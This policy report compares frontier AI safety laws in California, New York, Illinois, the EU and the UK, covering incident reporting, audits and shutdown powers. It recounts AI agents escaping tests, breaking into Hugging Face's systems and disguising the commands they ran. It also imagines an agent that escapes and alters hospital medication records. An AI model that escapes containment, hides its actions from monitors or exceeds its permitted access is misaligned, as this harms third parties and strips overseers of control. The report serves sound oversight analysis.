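The number of cases alone doesn't give an error rate, because nobody publishes how many filings are prepared with AI. Five hundred faulty filings would be one in 20 if lawyers and others had prepared 10,000 with AI, but one in 2,000 if they had prepared a million. The first rate would justify checking every filing by hand, whereas the second might justify a quick automatic search.

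Comparing companies by their reported incidents is also risky. A broad review of past activity led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations. A rival that had never searched its records would have fewer incidents to report and might look safer. A rise in reported incidents can therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are running more of them or that overseers are looking harder.

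Successful checks matter most for judging human oversight, but people rarely report them. A maintainer, for example, may reject bad code every week without asking whether a person or an agent wrote it. Case reports can still show weak points, such as when the right people received an alert but did not act on it.

Companies could supply some of the missing figures with little extra work. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will produce a record of every serious alert, the decision that followed and, in many cases, whether that decision was right. If OpenAI published how many tests its on-call staff paused, how many of those pauses were unnecessary and how many dangerous runs they let continue, outsiders could begin to estimate how well those staff do their job.

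## How frontier AI laws have worked so far

Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier AI to report their most serious safety incidents to the state, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union has applied its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies have published a lot under these laws, but the public has little evidence on whether the laws make AI safer. Much of the relevant information goes only to officials, and some of the duties haven't taken effect.

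### Four laws compared

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Every developer the law covers, regardless of revenue, must publish a transparency report on each new model and give employees a way to raise concerns.

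New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, duties and enforcement. The main difference is that Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit. Campaigners also wanted audits in the other two laws, but legislators took them out.

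| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of models on the EU market; more duties for systemic risk |
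| What must they publish? | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same | A summary of training content; safety documents go to the AI Office |
| How fast must they report incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Rules similar to the other states' | Without undue delay |
| Who audits? | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | An independent auditor | The AI Office can evaluate models; the code of practice adds outside evaluators |
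| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Similar to the other states' | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When does it apply? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Law since mid-2026 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

The penalties differ most for the largest companies. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so a single California fine of that size would hardly affect it, although fines for several violations would add up. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

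### California's first year

*Trust but Verify (2026)*, a 10 November Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 is a compromise in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims.

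So far the law has achieved more on disclosure than on verification, and even the disclosures required little new work from some companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers can meet the duty to publish transparency reports through their system cards, the documents that companies release with new models, if these already contain the necessary information. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, so two companies can both comply while publishing documents that readers cannot compare.

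The law also makes a company's promises legally binding but does not specify what it must promise. A company risks a penalty for breaking a published commitment but probably not if it withdraws the commitment first, which could encourage developers to promise less. Fewer than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though there is no sign that the law influenced its decision.

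In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey still considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, especially since lawmakers can learn from the disclosures, but it is less persuasive if nobody can check whether the disclosures are true.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but other accounts of the law support its description. According to McGuireWoods (2025), only the attorney general can enforce the law. The law prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, though Wilson Sonsini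 notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. To prove that a company misrepresented its monitoring, the attorney general would need to know how the monitoring worked, and the company holds most of that information.

The public knows even less about incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives the incident reports, but it won't publish its first summaries until 2027, and those will be anonymous and aggregated. They may give the number of reports without showing how many companies the reports came from.

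A low number would also be hard to interpret, because the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
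- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may not have qualified as a reportable incident. Some of the agents disguised the commands they ran, which might count as deceiving the developer, but the developer would be the first to judge whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, roughly more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a developer decides that an incident doesn't qualify, it doesn't have to send the report that officials could use to check its decision.

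The Carnegie paper recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. It also lists decisions the state must make early, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Sorting could matter a great deal, because an office that reads reports in order of arrival might reach an urgent one too late.

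Several people who worked on the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at OES, another at Anthropic, and an advisory group member at OpenAI. Such moves are common in a field with few specialists and don't make the recommendations wrong, but they are a reason to want evaluators who are independent of both the companies and the agency.

California has begun to set up a system for independent AI audits. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent assessment of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws should make it easier to find a credible auditor, but they do not by themselves ensure that developers are audited.

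Newsom proposed much stronger measures on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement. These are recommendations, and most would require new legislation.

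They also revive ideas that Newsom once rejected. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which, according to Lawfare, would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch". He argued that the bill would restrict all uses of frontier AI alike and did not fit the pace of technological change. The agents' escapes in 2026 may have changed his mind about shutdown powers, although he has not had to accept SB 1047's liability rules.

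Updating the law will also take time. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general revise its definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that under the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. That gives elected lawmakers control, but if developers find a way to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the 10^26 threshold won't cover those models until the legislature changes it.

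### European powers and postponed duties

The European Commission can go further than California. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can request documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict the model or to withdraw or recall it from the EU market. It can also fine a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers.

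A request for information is the natural first step, because officials need to know what happened before they order a remedy. Such requests need not become public, so a few months without public announcements does not show that the AI Office has done nothing. Four months is also too short to judge its enforcement fairly, because a complicated investigation could easily take longer.

Most of the EU's duties on human oversight do not apply yet. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as a recruiter's ranking software, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. This later date would probably apply to a radiologist's CT tool, if it counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device.

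Article 14, the Act's requirement for effective human oversight, therefore has no enforcement record. No authority has yet had to decide whether a warning about automation bias is enough, or whether a provider's stop button gives overseers real control. Claims that Article 14 works or has failed are predictions. The best evidence about it still comes from experiments, such as the Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers.

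Even after 2027, useful evidence may come slowly. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the EU's system for high-risk products relies largely on manufacturers declaring that they have followed the rules. An authority may look closely only after a complaint or an accident. For example, it might find that one hospital's overseers had too little time, but it would learn little about hospitals where nobody complained. Regulators could use the delay to run trials of different oversight arrangements, which would give them a better standard to measure against than the provider's instructions.

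### The ten gaps in British law

The United Kingdom has one of the best-known public bodies for testing AI models and no law that obliges developers to work with it. On 18 November 2026 a committee of MPs set out what is missing in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identified ten gaps:

1. The UK has not defined which harms are unacceptable and how much risk it will tolerate.
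2. No authority has a legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims as a matter of law.
4. Controls on training, internal use and containment before release are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. No authority has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights.
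9. People who suffer harm have inadequate routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

SB 53 would fill some of these gaps but not the most important ones. It has rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, requires a safety report before release, and makes large developers report on risks from internal use. It does not require an independent check of safety claims, give officials a general right to examine a model, or let anyone order a halt.

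According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks its provider can't control. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This division of work is sensible because the institute can keep its close relationship with developers, which has helped it recruit experts and get access to models, while another body makes the decisions that developers may resent.

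The committee also wants companies to report near misses. This proposal would probably improve the evidence on human oversight more than any of its others, because the reports would show who stopped an agent and how, including when an employee noticed the problem only by luck.

British law would still have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could stop a company from offering a model in Britain, but it could hardly inspect a training run in California without the company's cooperation. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, though it argues that ministers should legislate without waiting for one.

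Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for immediate government action. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee found that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of a dangerous one. The human rights committee is mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI systems, while the business committee concentrates on frontier models.

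The government has been sympathetic but vague about legislation. In a letter of 23 September, before the business committee reported, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but gave no timetable (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a different committee that people must always retain control over AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four "guardrails" for an international agreement in 2027. These include the ability to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, quick incident reports, and checks by independent experts.

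These aims cover several of the ten gaps. But Burnham's statement was not a formal reply to the business committee, and an international aim does not give British officials the right to see a model. The test of the government's position will be whether it introduces a bill giving officials that right and the power to stop a model, or continues to rely on companies' goodwill.

### An accord and a divided Congress

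The US federal government is relying on companies' goodwill for now. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord goes further than SB 53 on auditors, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. A company that dismissed its auditor would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure, but not a fine.

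The federal body that evaluates AI models is also small. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. A voluntary system needs outside experts even more than a compulsory one does, because officials can't require companies to give them the information they lack.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a much stricter 269-page draft bill, which two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published in June. Large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give the auditors access to their records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also give the federal testing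 body $100 million a year, about ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

In return, for three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. This is pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Critics fear that a weak federal law would remove the only binding rules that exist. Supporters want to spare companies fifty different sets of rules, an argument that has some force for AI in general but is weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws are so similar. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed these laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

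Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May the Justice Department had set up a group to bring lawsuits, but other steps had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Despite the order, companies must still comply with a state law unless a court or Congress overrides it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that federal challenges leave the laws' future uncertain.

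The elections of November 2026 made broad federal pre-emption of state AI laws less likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate had already rejected one broad pre-emption proposal by 99 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026). Trahan is now reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her changes would also extend incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, her co-author, has not agreed to them.

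His agreement matters because a bill needs Republican votes. If every Democratic senator supported it, it would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a bill by prolonging debate. By the latest House count, overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republican representatives, down from up to 40. A version that left stronger state laws in place would please California but offer Republicans less of what they wanted from the original bargain.

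Congress has other ways to strengthen oversight. Wiblin suggests lawmakers add money for the federal testing body to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. They could also question company staff under oath about failed safety tests and the models now in training. These hearings could produce some of the evidence that SB 53's anonymous summaries will leave out, though lawmakers can't use them to order a developer to stop.

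### One incident under these laws

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027 a large developer in California discovers that one of its agents has escaped from a test and broken into a New York hospital group's network. The agent altered medication records, and a wrong dose injured a patient. Other records may still be wrong. The agent runs on a model that the developer also sells in Europe.

Under California law, this is a critical safety incident because the developer lost control of a model and someone was hurt. Other patients are in imminent danger, so the developer must tell an appropriate agency within 24 hours. New York's law, by then in force for ten days, allows 72 hours.

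| Who must be told? | By when? | Can they order a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate agency, such as the police | Tuesday 12 January | SB 53 gives them no such power |
| California's OES | Tuesday 26 January | No |
| New York's AI oversight office | Thursday 14 January | RAISE gives it no such power |
| The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay, if EU rules treat this as a serious incident | Yes, for the model on the EU market |
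| The UK's AI Security Institute | No legal deadline | No |
| The hospital group | No deadline in SB 53 | It can disconnect its own network |

The hospital group needs the information most urgently, because its staff could check the records before giving anyone another dose. Under SB 53, however, reports go to public authorities. Other laws or contracts may require the developer to warn the hospital, and a responsible company would do so immediately, but a frontier AI law could easily make that duty explicit.

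A small change in the facts could remove even the duty to report in California. If the agent had copied billing data and hurt nobody, the developer would have to decide whether the agent had deceived its monitors in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The developer might reasonably conclude that the agent hadn't, and OES might never learn of the break-in.

All these deadlines also start at discovery or later. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover that its agent had entered the Australian portal. A 15-day deadline would have allowed the notice to arrive on day 59, earlier than the actual day 84 but still very late. Shorter deadlines help only if developers also monitor their agents well enough to detect incidents.

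Nobody outside the company is likely to stop such an attack in progress. In July, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, and the shortest deadline in any of these laws is 24 hours after discovery, so the developer and the hospital have to act first. A government power to order a halt would be more useful afterwards, when the developer wants to restart the tests. In October, OpenAI could make that decision alone. Under Newsom's proposals, California could order an emergency shutdown, but lawmakers would still have to decide who may lift it and what evidence the company must provide first.
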